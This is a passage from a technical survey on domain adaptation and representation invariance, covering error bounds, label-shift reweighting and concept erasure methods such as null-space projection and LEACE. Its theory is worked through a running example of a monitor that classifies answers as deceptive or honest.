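KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, D_JS is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Its square root, d_JS, behaves like an ordinary distance, in that the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

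Write S for the source domain and T for the target. If the class shares of the two domains are at least as far apart as their representations, then

source error + target error ≥ ½ [d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T)]²

The proof has four steps:

1. The classifier computes its verdicts from Z, and processing data can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. The verdicts in the two domains are therefore no further apart than the representations.
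2. Within one domain, the distance between the true class shares and the shares of the verdicts is at most the square root of the error.
3. Going from the source's true classes to its verdicts, then to the target's verdicts, then to the target's true classes gives d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ √(source error) + d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) + √(target error).
4. For any two errors a and b, (√a + √b)² is at most 2(a + b). Moving the distance between the representations to the left and squaring gives the theorem.

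For the monitor, the class shares are 80:20 and 20:80, and their average is 50:50. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.278. If Z is exactly invariant, the errors must sum to at least half of that, or 0.14. This bound is valid but much weaker than the elementary bound of 0.6. For the content signal, which is not invariant, the theorem gives a bound of only 0.006, while the elementary argument gives 0.12. Zhao and Gordon compare the two kinds of bound and show that the elementary one is larger whenever invariance is exact.

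Either bound implies that when Z is invariant, reducing error in the source domain can increase it in the target domain. This is a problem for domain adaptation, where the developer can measure only the source error. If the monitor made no errors on role-play answers and Z were invariant, it would also flag 80% of factual answers, and at least 60% of its verdicts on factual answers would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues also show that training a separate encoder for each domain doesn't avoid the problem, because both domains still share a final classifier that can't distinguish between them.

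### Several training domains

The elementary argument extends to any number of domains. If a third source had a base rate of 50%, an invariant monitor could set q to 0.5 and make no errors there, but its error rate would still be at least 30% in each of the other two. If the three sources were equally common, its average error rate would be at least 20%.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculate how much class signal can survive. Let Δ be the difference in base rates between two domains, and let H(Y) and H(D) be the uncertainty about the class and the domain, in bits. Among all representations that are independent of the domain, the largest possible value of I(Z; Y) is

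H(Y) − Δ · H(D)

The theorem assumes that the input determines both the class and the domain. For the monitor, H(Y) and H(D) are both 1 bit and Δ is 0.6, so at most 0.4 bits of the class signal can remain. All three codes reach this limit. Code B covers 60% of answers and leaves a full bit of uncertainty about each, while the other two codes leave none.

This result weights each domain by its size. If role-play supplied only 5% of answers, H(D) would fall to 0.29 bits and the unavoidable loss to 0.17. The result also applies to domain generalisation, because it concerns only the training domains. Zhao and colleagues state that its implications hold for more than two domains and classes.

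A developer also wants to know about the domain that training never saw. Phung, Le and colleagues (2021), in *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources*, compare the class shares of the pooled training data with those of the new domain. With d as the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, they prove for any number of classes that

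d(Y_pool, Y_new) ≤ √(training loss) + d(Z_pool, Z_new) + √(new-domain loss)

Half the answers in the monitor's pooled training data are deceptive. If half of a new source's answers were also deceptive, the left side would be zero and the inequality would impose no loss. If nearly all of the new source's answers were deceptive, a monitor that had a low training loss and represented the new source like the old ones would have to do badly on the new source. The developer usually doesn't know which case applies.

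### Equal base rates are not enough

All these bounds are zero when the domains have the same class shares, but alignment can still fail completely. In the example by Zhao and colleagues mentioned earlier, each input is a single number:

| Domain | Inputs | Class 1 | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Uniform between −1 and 0 | Above −½ | −½ or below |
| Target | Uniform between 1 and 2 | Below 1½ | 1½ or above |

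Half the inputs in each domain belong to class 1. A classifier that predicts class 1 for inputs between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either domain.

If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so the representation is exactly marginally invariant. But class 1 is now the upper half of the range in the source and the lower half in the target. Any prediction for a given z is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier's source and target errors always sum to 1.

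An encoder that added 1 to source inputs as before but replaced each target input x with 2 − x would have worked. Both domains would again be uniform between 0 and 1, and class 1 would be the upper half in both. The two encoders achieve the same source error and alignment, so the developer would need target labels or prior knowledge of how the domains correspond to choose between them.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, proved a lower bound that covers this case:

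target error ≥ m − source error − distance between the representations

The mismatch m is how often the correct label for a given Z differs between the domains, taking the larger of the rates on source inputs and on target inputs. On source inputs, a classifier with low source error must disagree with the target's labels about as often as the source's labels do. The distance term limits how much that rate can change on target inputs. With the first encoder, m is 1 and the other two terms are 0, so the target error must be 1. With the second encoder, m is 0.

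Mehra and colleagues illustrate the problem with domains that each consist of clusters in a plane. In their favorable case, the upper half of the plane is class 1 in both domains, and alignment produces no target errors. The unfavorable case has the same unlabelled points, but the target's classes are swapped. Training finds the same encoder, and every target prediction is wrong. In a third, ambiguous case, two encoders minimise the training objective equally well, one with low target error and one with high.

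Any method without target labels would fail in the unfavorable case, so the failure isn't specific to invariance. The interval example is stronger evidence against alignment, because a simple classifier worked in both domains until the encoder aligned them. Neither example shows how often training produces a bad alignment in practice.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in digit classifiers. They applied domain-adversarial training to four source-target pairs drawn from MNIST, USPS and SVHN, data sets in which the ten digits are not equally common. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. A developer who monitored only source accuracy would have continued training past the best point.

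They attributed the fall to the differences in class shares. The experiment fits that explanation, but a bad alignment like the one in the interval example could produce the same curves. Phung and colleagues found in 2021 that too much alignment can also reduce accuracy when the experiment varies something other than class shares. They trained on versions of Colored MNIST in which the color agreed with the class 60% to 100% of the time. In a new domain with 70% agreement, moderate alignment improved accuracy and strong alignment reduced it. In a domain with 5% agreement, accuracy was highest without alignment.

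A more recent experiment varies the distribution of the labels separately from other differences between the domains. In *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, Kharuk (2026) simulated a grid of nine detectors that record particle showers from cosmic rays. A neural network estimates each shower's energy, and the labelled source data can differ from the target in the detectors' response, in the physics of the shower, or in how common each energy is. Adversarial training handled the first two differences when energies had the same distribution in both domains. When the distributions differed, it pulled the predicted energies towards the source's distribution. Physicists often want to measure the target's energy distribution, so the method biased a result it was meant to make more reliable. The simulation is simplified and the network predicts a number instead of a class, but the experiment reproduces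 the problem under controlled conditions.

### Reweighting the classes before alignment

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended the Jensen-Shannon theorem to any number of classes, then proposed a way around it. Their method aligns the target with a reweighted version of the source that has the target's class shares. Each class y gets the weight

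w_y = (share of y in the target) / (share of y in the source)

With role-play as the source and factual questions as the target, deceptive answers get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and honest ones a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Of all role-play answers, 72% are deceptive and trigger the content signal, and 2% are honest and trigger it. After reweighting, the signal fires on 0.72 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 4 = 26% of role-play answers, the same rate as on factual ones. The domain head can no longer use the signal to identify the source, so training no longer pushes the encoder to remove it.

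The method assumes *generalised label shift*, which is conditional invariance between the source and the target. Under this assumption, Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the source and target errors sum to at most twice the classifier's error on its worst source class. For the content signal, this bound is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, which equals the actual sum.

The target has no labels, so the developer has to estimate its class shares. Under the same assumption, this takes only the classifier's confusion matrix on the source and the share of each verdict on the target. For the monitor, the equations are

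0.72 w₁ + 0.02 w₀ = 0.26
0.08 w₁ + 0.18 w₀ = 0.74

where w₁ is the weight for deceptive answers and w₀ the weight for honest ones. The solution is 0.25 and 4, as before. With real samples, solving such equations directly can magnify small errors, so the method looks for the best-fitting weights that are not negative. It updates them after each pass through the data as the encoder changes.

In 2020 Tachet des Combes and colleagues compared this method with ordinary domain-adversarial training. To create larger differences in class shares, they also made skewed versions of the data sets by keeping only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. These are average target accuracies in per cent:

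| Data | No adaptation | Adversarial | Reweighted, estimated weights | Reweighted, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS digits | 77.17 | 93.15 | 94.90 | 95.27 |
| VisDA, synthetic to real images | 48.39 | 61.88 | 63.52 | 64.19 |
| VisDA, skewed | 49.02 | 52.85 | 60.18 | 62.10 |
| Office-Home object images, skewed | 51.34 | 51.83 | 57.61 | 60.87 |

On the skewed object images, ordinary adversarial training was hardly better than no adaptation, while reweighting restored a clear gain. In another 100 digit-recognition tasks, made by removing classes from one domain, reweighting improved accuracy every time, by 6.55 percentage points on average. The gains were larger when the class shares differed more between domains. The average gain was smaller, at 2.25 points, over a method whose domain head already takes the class predictions as input along with Z.

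An ablation links these gains to the alignment step. On skewed digits, ordinary adversarial training reached 83.24%. Reweighting only the classification loss gave 84.52%, but reweighting only the domain loss gave 94.41%. Ordinary adversarial training also lost accuracy after a few passes through these data, as in the 2019 digit experiment, while the reweighted version kept improving. This is better evidence than the original curves that class shares caused the decline. However, the table gives the highest accuracy each method reached during training, and a developer without target labels would not know when to stop.

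The weights can also be wrong. Suppose the monitor starts with equal weights, makes no errors on role-play answers and aligns the two sources perfectly. It then flags 80% of factual answers, so the estimation step puts the share of deceptive factual answers at 80%. This gives equal weights again, and the procedure does not correct them. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a general version of this and acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the true weights. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) raises a similar concern, that the data may not determine the class shares and the invariant representation when a method must learn both together.

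Reweighting does not fix the interval example either. The base rates are the same in both domains, so every weight is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary alignment. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that reweighted alignment achieves conditional invariance if each class occupies its own region of the representation and that region is the same in both domains. The bad encoder violates the second condition because it gives class 1 the upper half in one domain and the lower half in the other.

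Kharuk adapts the idea to energies by reweighting the simulated showers until the network's estimated energy distributions match. To choose the strength of the adversarial term without target labels, Kharuk trains several networks from different random starting points and prefers settings where their predictions agree. In every case studied, the result was within 25% of the best one that target labels would have identified. However, networks with the same bias would also agree, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

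### Which representations the bounds restrict

The base-rate bounds count against removing everything that identifies the domain. An advocate of removal can reply that the base rates in training are often an accident of data collection. In domain generalisation every training example has a label, so the developer can resample each domain to the same base rate before aligning them, which removes the conflict within the training data. However, Wang and Veitch's two-bit experiments showed that such reweighting can help or hurt, depending on the causal structure.

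The bounds don't apply where the causal view requires conditional invariance, and the content signal meets that requirement with an error of only 10%. They still apply in the confounded outcome structure, where the causal view requires marginal invariance. If base rates differ in that structure, a classifier restricted to features that the nuisance doesn't affect can't avoid the resulting loss.

The bounds do not restrict a method that keeps the domain signal, or one that removes it from Z but lets the final classifier identify the domain separately. Jiang and colleagues similarly choose a final classifier according to a domain's style. With the three codes, a monitor also given the source would make no errors, because code B always means deceptive in role-play and honest in factual answers. For an answer from a third source, the monitor would still have to learn what code B means there.

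## When the nuisance and the class share features

Base rates limit any representation that hides the domain completely. Separately, the same parts of a representation may carry both nuisance and class signal, so deleting one can damage the other. A better method of locating the nuisance can sometimes prevent this damage, but in other cases no method could.

### Representations that cannot be inverted

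An encoder is *invertible* if someone could recover the input X from the representation Z. An encoder that removes a nuisance is not invertible, because it gives the same Z to inputs that differ only in the nuisance. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, showed that this can change what Z implies about the class, even when P(Y | X) is the same in both domains. In domain d, the class probabilities for a value z are an average over all the inputs x that the encoder maps to z:

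P_d(Y | z) = Σ_x P(Y | x) · P_d(x | z)

Each input has the same class probabilities in both domains, but the mix of inputs that the encoder maps to a representation z may differ, so the class probabilities given z may differ too. An encoder that merges only inputs with the same class probabilities avoids this problem, but the developer has no target labels to check whether the encoder does so.

In their variable-selection example, each input is a point (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The class is 1 when x₂ is positive. Points are spread evenly over two quadrants in each domain:

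| Quadrant | Domain | x₁ | x₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Source | Negative | Positive | 1 |
| Lower right | Source | Positive | Negative | 0 |
| Upper right | Target | Positive | Positive | 1 |
| Lower left | Target | Negative | Negative | 0 |

The encoder must keep one coordinate and discard the other. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains, so either choice gives exact marginal invariance. If the encoder keeps x₂, the rule "class 1 when positive" makes no errors in either domain. If it keeps x₁, the rule "class 1 when negative" makes no errors on the source but misclassifies every target point. Source error and the distance between domains are zero in both cases, so the developer can't use them to choose between the encoders.

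Johansson and colleagues point out that no method could solve this problem without further assumptions, because the source labels fit both rules. A classifier that weighted both coordinates equally, predicting class 1 when x₂ is greater than x₁, would be right on all of the source and half of the target. The example is therefore stronger evidence against discarding a coordinate based on source data alone than against invariance itself.

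They also propose requiring only that values of Z common in the target not be rare in the source, which is weaker than requiring the distributions to match. The monitor's content signal meets this requirement because neither of its values is rare in role-play answers. Their bound on target error still includes a term for information that a non-invertible encoder loses, and the size of that term can't be determined from source data.

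### A probe for the nuisance also uses the class

*Concept erasure* means editing a representation so that a probe can no longer read a chosen property from it. *Iterative null-space projection*, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with a series of linear probes:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the nuisance from Z, and let w be its weight vector, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove from every representation its component along w, so that z becomes z − (w·z)w.
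3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing.

Deleting the directions that probes use to predict the nuisance removes the right directions only if the probes use only nuisance features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use class features even under favorable conditions. They assume that the class and the nuisance occupy separate coordinates of the representation Z, that the nuisance coordinates alone identify the nuisance perfectly, and that training maximizes the probe's *margin*, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest examples. If the class features also separate the nuisance values among those nearest examples, the probe gives the class features some weight because this widens the margin.

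A two-dimensional case shows how this happens. Suppose the class and the nuisance go together in 80% of the data:

| Class feature | Nuisance feature | Class | Nuisance | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Present | 40% |
| −0.75 | −1 | 0 | Absent | 40% |
| −0.75 | 3 | 0 | Present | 10% |
| 0.75 | −3 | 1 | Absent | 10% |

A probe that uses only the nuisance feature separates "present" from "absent" perfectly, and the nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe with the direction (0.6, 0.8) also does, and its nearest examples are at a distance of 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.25. No other direction has a wider margin, so training produces this probe.

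Now take a new input with class feature 1 and nuisance feature 2. Its component along the probe's direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and projection gives

(1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24)

The class feature has changed sign, so an existing classifier that relies on that sign now gives the wrong answer. An input with class feature 1 and nuisance feature −2 becomes (1.6, −1.2) and is still classified correctly. After the projection, the classifier's output therefore depends on the nuisance feature, which it previously ignored.

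Retraining the classifier can't repair the damage, because the two common kinds of example, (0.75, 1) and (−0.75, −1), belong to opposite classes but both become (0, 0). A second probe would still find the nuisance from the rare examples, but only one direction is left, and deleting it would leave nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that each new projection shrinks the representation and enough of them can destroy all the information in it.

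A 2022 study used four data sets to test a method for removing nuisance features. It started with classifiers trained not to use the nuisance, so ideal removal would have left their accuracy unchanged. The study also varied the correlation between class and nuisance, measured as the share of examples in which the two agreed, with 50% meaning no correlation.

| Data | Class | Nuisance | Accuracy after repeated projection |
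|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Contains a number word | Sentence length | 50% at every correlation |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction or not | Negation words | Chance, except with no correlation |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Mentions another user | Author's gender | Below 60%, except with no correlation |
| Twitter-AAE | Positive or negative sentiment | Author's race | Below 60%, except with no correlation |

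On the synthetic text, accuracy fell sooner when the correlation was higher, and the real data sets showed a similar pattern. Stopping the removal early was not a safe alternative, because the classifier could still be sensitive to sentence length. When accuracy dropped on the synthetic text with 80% agreement, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began. These tests kept the final classifier fixed, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from features that the projections mixed together rather than destroyed.

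The results also undermine *amnesic probing*, in which researchers delete a property from a model's representation and treat a fall in accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. In these tests, accuracy fell even though the classifier had not used the property.

Kumar and colleagues found a related problem with domain-adversarial training. They prove that an encoder can keep some of the nuisance, hold the adversary's accuracy as low as a clean encoder would, and give the class a wider margin. Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation on MultiNLI but did not eliminate it, and it produced no significant reduction on the other three data sets. The probe's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped falling at about the rate at which class and negation agreed. Class features alone predict negation that often, so a clean representation would give the same accuracy, and a developer can't tell from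 it whether removal succeeded.

### Erasing with the smallest change

*Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) doesn't need a probe. Belrose et al. (2023) prove that, for any convex loss function, no linear classifier can predict the nuisance with a lower average loss than a constant guess if, and only if, the average representation is the same for every value of the nuisance. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier can't do better on the real data than it would if every representation were replaced by the average for its nuisance value. With equal averages, that replacement would give the classifier the same input every time, so it could only make a constant guess.

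An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal. For a nuisance with two values, it can do this by deleting one direction, the difference between the two averages. The formula is

r(z) = z − A⁺PA(z − E[Z])

The matrix A rescales the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and A⁺ reverses the rescaling. P projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the nuisance. Among all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that make the averages equal, this one changes the representation least in mean squared distance.

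In 2023, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from representations of short biographies before a classifier predicted each person's profession from them. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. In a separate test on parts of speech, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of null-space projection deleted 360 without completely removing the part-of-speech information.

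LEACE also does better than null-space projection in the two-dimensional case. The average representation is (0.45, 1.4) with the nuisance present and (−0.45, −1.4) with it absent, so LEACE deletes the direction (0.45, 1.4). One number remains, proportional to 1.4 times the class feature minus 0.45 times the nuisance feature:

| Class | Nuisance present | Nuisance absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
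| 0 | −2.4 | −0.6 |

The sign of the number still gives the class perfectly. The number averages zero whether the nuisance is present or absent, so a linear probe can't find the nuisance, but anyone who knows the class can read the nuisance from the number's size. The deleted direction also contains some of the class feature, because class and nuisance correlate.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that any two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions once a linear classifier is retrained without regularisation. For such a classifier, editing the remaining directions more carefully can't recover the class signal lost with the deleted ones. How the eraser treats the remaining directions can matter when the final classifier stays fixed or uses regularisation, and for those cases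 they designed a projection that erases the nuisance and exactly preserves the covariance between the representation and the class.

### What complete erasure costs

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the leftover information in the two-dimensional case is unavoidable. If a binary class and a binary nuisance are correlated, and the average representation still differs between the classes after erasure, then the two nuisance values can't have equal average representations both overall and within each class. Hiding the nuisance from linear probes overall must therefore either remove the linear class signal or leave the nuisance readable within at least one class.

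One study used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The class is pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the nuisance is a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. A linear score that tracked only the disease would therefore be much higher on average for images with a tube. LEACE requires the two averages to be equal, so, like marginal invariance, it makes the score a worse guide to the disease.

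He and colleagues measured the effect with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The representations came from a model pretrained on chest X-rays.

| What the classifier predicts | No erasure | LEACE | Class-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
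| The same, images without tubes | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, given the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Some of the fall from 0.907 to 0.731 may be desirable, because a classifier that relies on signs of treatment to detect pneumothorax is little use for finding untreated patients. But performance also fell among images without tubes, where the tube can't serve as a shortcut, so LEACE removed class signal too. After erasure, the linear classifier was worse at detecting treated cases than untreated ones.

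The cost depends on how strongly class and nuisance correlate. Let β be the difference between the two rates of pneumothorax, here 0.77, and let a be the AUROC among images with the same tube status. If a is the same with and without a tube, and scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the AUROC for separating treated patients from healthy people without tubes becomes

Φ((1 − β) · Φ⁻¹(a))

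where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a at 0.886, this gives 0.61, which is also what He and colleagues measured. Their full calculation allows a to differ between groups, and it slightly overestimated the loss on these X-rays. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, it predicted the loss with an average error of about 0.003. Most of those pairs correlated only weakly, and the loss from this source averaged just 0.011 to 0.014.

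*Class-conditional LEACE*, the proposed alternative, equalises the averages within each class instead of overall, which is a linear version of conditional invariance. In the two-dimensional case, examples of the same class differ only in the nuisance feature, so it deletes that feature and leaves the class feature intact. On the X-rays, it avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss, and among X-rays with the same diagnosis, the tube was no easier to detect than after LEACE.

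The strongest evidence for class-conditional LEACE comes from this one pair of attributes. Across the face attributes, it helped only where class and nuisance correlated strongly, and the average improvement did not pass the planned significance test after correction for multiple comparisons. The method also needs examples of every combination of class and nuisance. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without pneumothorax, so its estimate for that group used about 100 training examples.

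The small neural network lost little from either kind of erasure and could still detect the tube. Both methods remove only what linear classifiers can use. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) instead considers erasure that works against any classifier. If Z reveals nothing about the nuisance N, the information it can keep about the input has an upper limit:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | N)

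H(X | N) is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the nuisance is known. Suppose four text samples are equally likely, two in Spanish and two in English. Identifying a sample takes 2 bits, and its language accounts for one of them, so at most 1 bit can remain after language is erased. An eraser reaches this limit by pairing each Spanish sample with a different English one and giving each pair its own code.

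Reaching the limit doesn't guarantee that the class is preserved. If English and Spanish each have one sample of computer code and one of prose, pairing the samples across languages keeps 1 bit about the input whether code is paired with code, which preserves the class perfectly, or with prose, which destroys it. The result also assumes a finite set of inputs, each of which occurs with only one value of the nuisance. The paper shows how to reach the limit when the input probabilities under each nuisance value are the same apart from their order. Otherwise, its method still erases the nuisance completely but keeps less information.

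### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

These methods assume that the class doesn't depend on the feature they remove. Developers sometimes treat a feature as a nuisance because a classifier relies on it too much, even though the class does depend on it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish such features with two probabilities:

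- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example's class would change if the feature changed.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example of another class would produce the class in question.

A film director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency for predicting the sentiment of a review. In inference tasks, negation has high necessity but low sufficiency. For example, the claim that a sum will not grow contradicts a statement that it compounds over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. A classifier that ignores negation would miss this, but one that always treats negation as a sign of contradiction would also make mistakes, because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing.

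Such a feature can be essential even if it doesn't correlate with the class. In one synthetic task, the class is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: the first two symbols of a sequence match, or the symbol "2" appears in it. Suppose each condition holds in half the sequences, independently of the other. The presence of "2" alone then carries no information about the class, yet a classifier that can't detect it does no better than chance. A developer who checked only for correlation with the class would wrongly conclude that the feature was safe to remove.

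In 2022, Joshi and colleagues compared two features in an inference task. One was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first, which often matters to whether the second follows from the first. The other was a pair of exclamation marks that the researchers added. They balanced the training data so that neither feature correlated with the class, then used null-space projection to remove each feature. After about 300 projections, probes could no longer easily detect word overlap, and accuracy on the most affected group had fallen sharply. Removing the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy.

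The data were balanced, so a correlation between class and nuisance doesn't explain the fall. Joshi and colleagues argue that the classifier needs word overlap in combination with other features, so deleting the overlap destroys the combinations too. But 300 projections may also delete unrelated information, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall a more precise eraser would have caused.

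The distinction also helps explain why some debiasing methods make a bias easier to extract. After balancing, word overlap was as easy to extract from the representation as before, but exclamation marks were much harder. A model that learns to combine overlap with other evidence has to represent overlap, but it doesn't need to represent exclamation marks once they stop predicting the class.

It is hard to test whether a classifier relies too heavily on a necessary feature, because changing the feature should often change the prediction. Researchers instead keep the feature fixed and change the rest of the input, but those changes can also affect accuracy. For example, one model correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary sentence pairs with high overlap where the second sentence did not follow from the first, but 56.2% of such pairs in a challenge set. The challenge set contains grammatical constructions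 that are rare in the training data, so the lower accuracy may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

Negation can correlate with contradiction both because it changes what sentences mean and because the people who wrote the examples often produced contradictions by negating the first sentence. Training should remove the influence of that habit and keep the effect on meaning, but deleting negation from the representation removes both. The source of an answer can raise the same problem for the monitor. "I am a doctor" may be deceptive as an answer to a factual question but not as a line in a play, so a monitor that can't distinguish these sources may be unable to judge the sentence.

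### Invariance to changes that alter the class

A classifier can also become too invariant without anyone trying to remove a nuisance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied image classifiers built from invertible networks in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. These networks discard no information, so the full representation is enough to reconstruct the image exactly. But the prediction depends only on the class scores, which are a few of the numbers in that representation.

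Jacobsen and colleagues took an invertible network's class scores for one image and its remaining output numbers for another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The new image looked like the second one, but the classifier gave it exactly the same scores as the first. An invertible representation therefore avoids the loss of information that Johansson and colleagues described, but it doesn't ensure that the classifier uses that information. Jacobsen and colleagues traced the problem to the standard training loss, which doesn't encourage a classifier to use more class features once a few are enough to fit the training labels. They proposed adding a loss term that discourages the network from leaving class information in the numbers that aren't used for prediction.

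Training for robustness can make this worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined classifiers trained to give the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of a training image. This form of augmentation assumes that no change of that size alters the class. If an image of a 3 lies within that distance of an image of an 8, a classifier that labels everything within that distance of the 8 as an 8 must misclassify the 3.

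Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to images of handwritten digits that led people to read a different digit but left the classifier's answer the same. Classifiers trained to resist ordinary adversarial changes did worse on these images. Some of them had a mathematical guarantee that their answer would stay constant, and it did, even though the correct answer had changed. Tests that alter only the nuisance can't detect this failure, so a developer also needs examples in which a small change alters the class.

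## Whether a domain-specific signal will hold in new domains

Removing a nuisance feature, even cleanly, lowers accuracy wherever that feature would have helped. Whether removal is worthwhile depends on how often the feature's relation to the class holds in new domains, and on whether developers can tell this from the training domains.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the monitor's content signal is right 75% of the time instead of 90%, and the base rates are still 80% for role-play answers and 20% for factual ones. As with the 70% signal in the worst-case example, the most accurate rule on the training data uses only the source and is right 80% of the time. A monitor that ignores the source is right 75% of the time whatever the base rates are.

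If the base rates reverse after deployment, the source-based rule is right only 20% of the time. Let p be the probability that they hold. Using the source gives higher expected accuracy if

80p + 20(1 − p) > 75

which requires p to be above 11/12, or about 0.92. The threshold is high because the source adds 5 percentage points when the pattern holds and costs 55 when it reverses.

Milder shifts lower the threshold. In this table the pattern either stays as it was in training or weakens to the level shown, with the share of deceptive factual answers changing by the same amount in the opposite direction:

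| Deceptive share of role-play answers after a shift | Accuracy of the source-based rule after the shift | Probability of no shift needed to justify using the source |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Above 0.92 |
| 50% | 50% | Above 0.83 |
| 70% | 70% | Above 0.50 |
| 76% | 76% | Any |

If there are more than two possibilities, the developer can average the deceptive share across them, weighting each by its probability. The source-based rule has the higher expected accuracy if that average is above 75%.

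The source can be useful even below the threshold. Suppose p is 0.9 and a full reversal is the only alternative. The most accurate monitor then gives the same verdicts as the content signal alone, but its probabilities differ. When the signal fires, the monitor assigns a probability of deception of 0.90 to a role-play answer and 0.51 to a factual one. A monitor that ignores the source would assign 0.75 to both. Knowing the source would therefore help a developer whose reviewers check the most suspicious answers first.

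### What the training domains can show

If the pattern has held in all n earlier deployments, and the developer started with no idea how often it holds, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will hold next time. This exceeds 11/12 only when n is more than 10. PACS, a dataset of images in four styles, provides only three training domains for each test domain.

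The kind of domain matters as well as the number of domains. In 2022, Salaudeen and Koyejo added a domain to Colored MNIST in which the relationship between color and class was reversed, and accuracy in the worst domain moved much closer to the median. It stayed far from the median when the added domain kept the direction of that relationship and only made it weaker.

A feature can also look stable because the training domains have something irrelevant in common. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, give shared acquisition processes, backgrounds and preprocessing artifacts as examples. If every training hospital processed its scans with the same software, traces of that software would pass a test of invariance across hospitals. Cheng and Li propose testing instead whether predictions fail when part of the representation changes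 and hold when the rest changes. This shows what the classifier uses in the training domains, but the relation between those features and the label can still change in a new domain.

Invariance learned on the training domains may not hold in new domains either. In 2022, *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* reported that many methods made representations invariant across the training domains but not on unseen ones. Representations that were more invariant on unseen domains also had lower error there.

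### How many domains are enough

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, treat the training domains as a random sample from a population of domains, just as statistics usually treats examples. The developer wants a classifier whose error is at most τ in nearly all the other domains. They assume that some available classifier has error at most τ − α in every domain, but assume nothing about how the domains are related.

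Ordinary training can fail in this setting. Suppose one classifier has an error of 0.3 in every domain, while another has no errors in half of the domains and an error of 0.5 in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25. Dwork and colleagues instead select the first because its error in its worst training domain is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the second.

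The number of domains this method needs depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of domains that can be shattered. A set is *shattered* if, however it is split into two groups, some available classifier has an error below τ − α on every domain in the first group and above τ on every domain in the second. When the dimension is high, success in some domains is weak evidence of success in others.

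Suppose the developer can choose between two monitors, one that follows the weakened content signal and one that follows the source, with τ = 0.30 and α = 0.04. In a domain with reversed base rates, the first has an error of 0.25 and the second 0.80, so this domain is shattered. Shattering two domains would take four classifiers, one for each combination of success and failure, and the developer has only two, so the dimension is 1.

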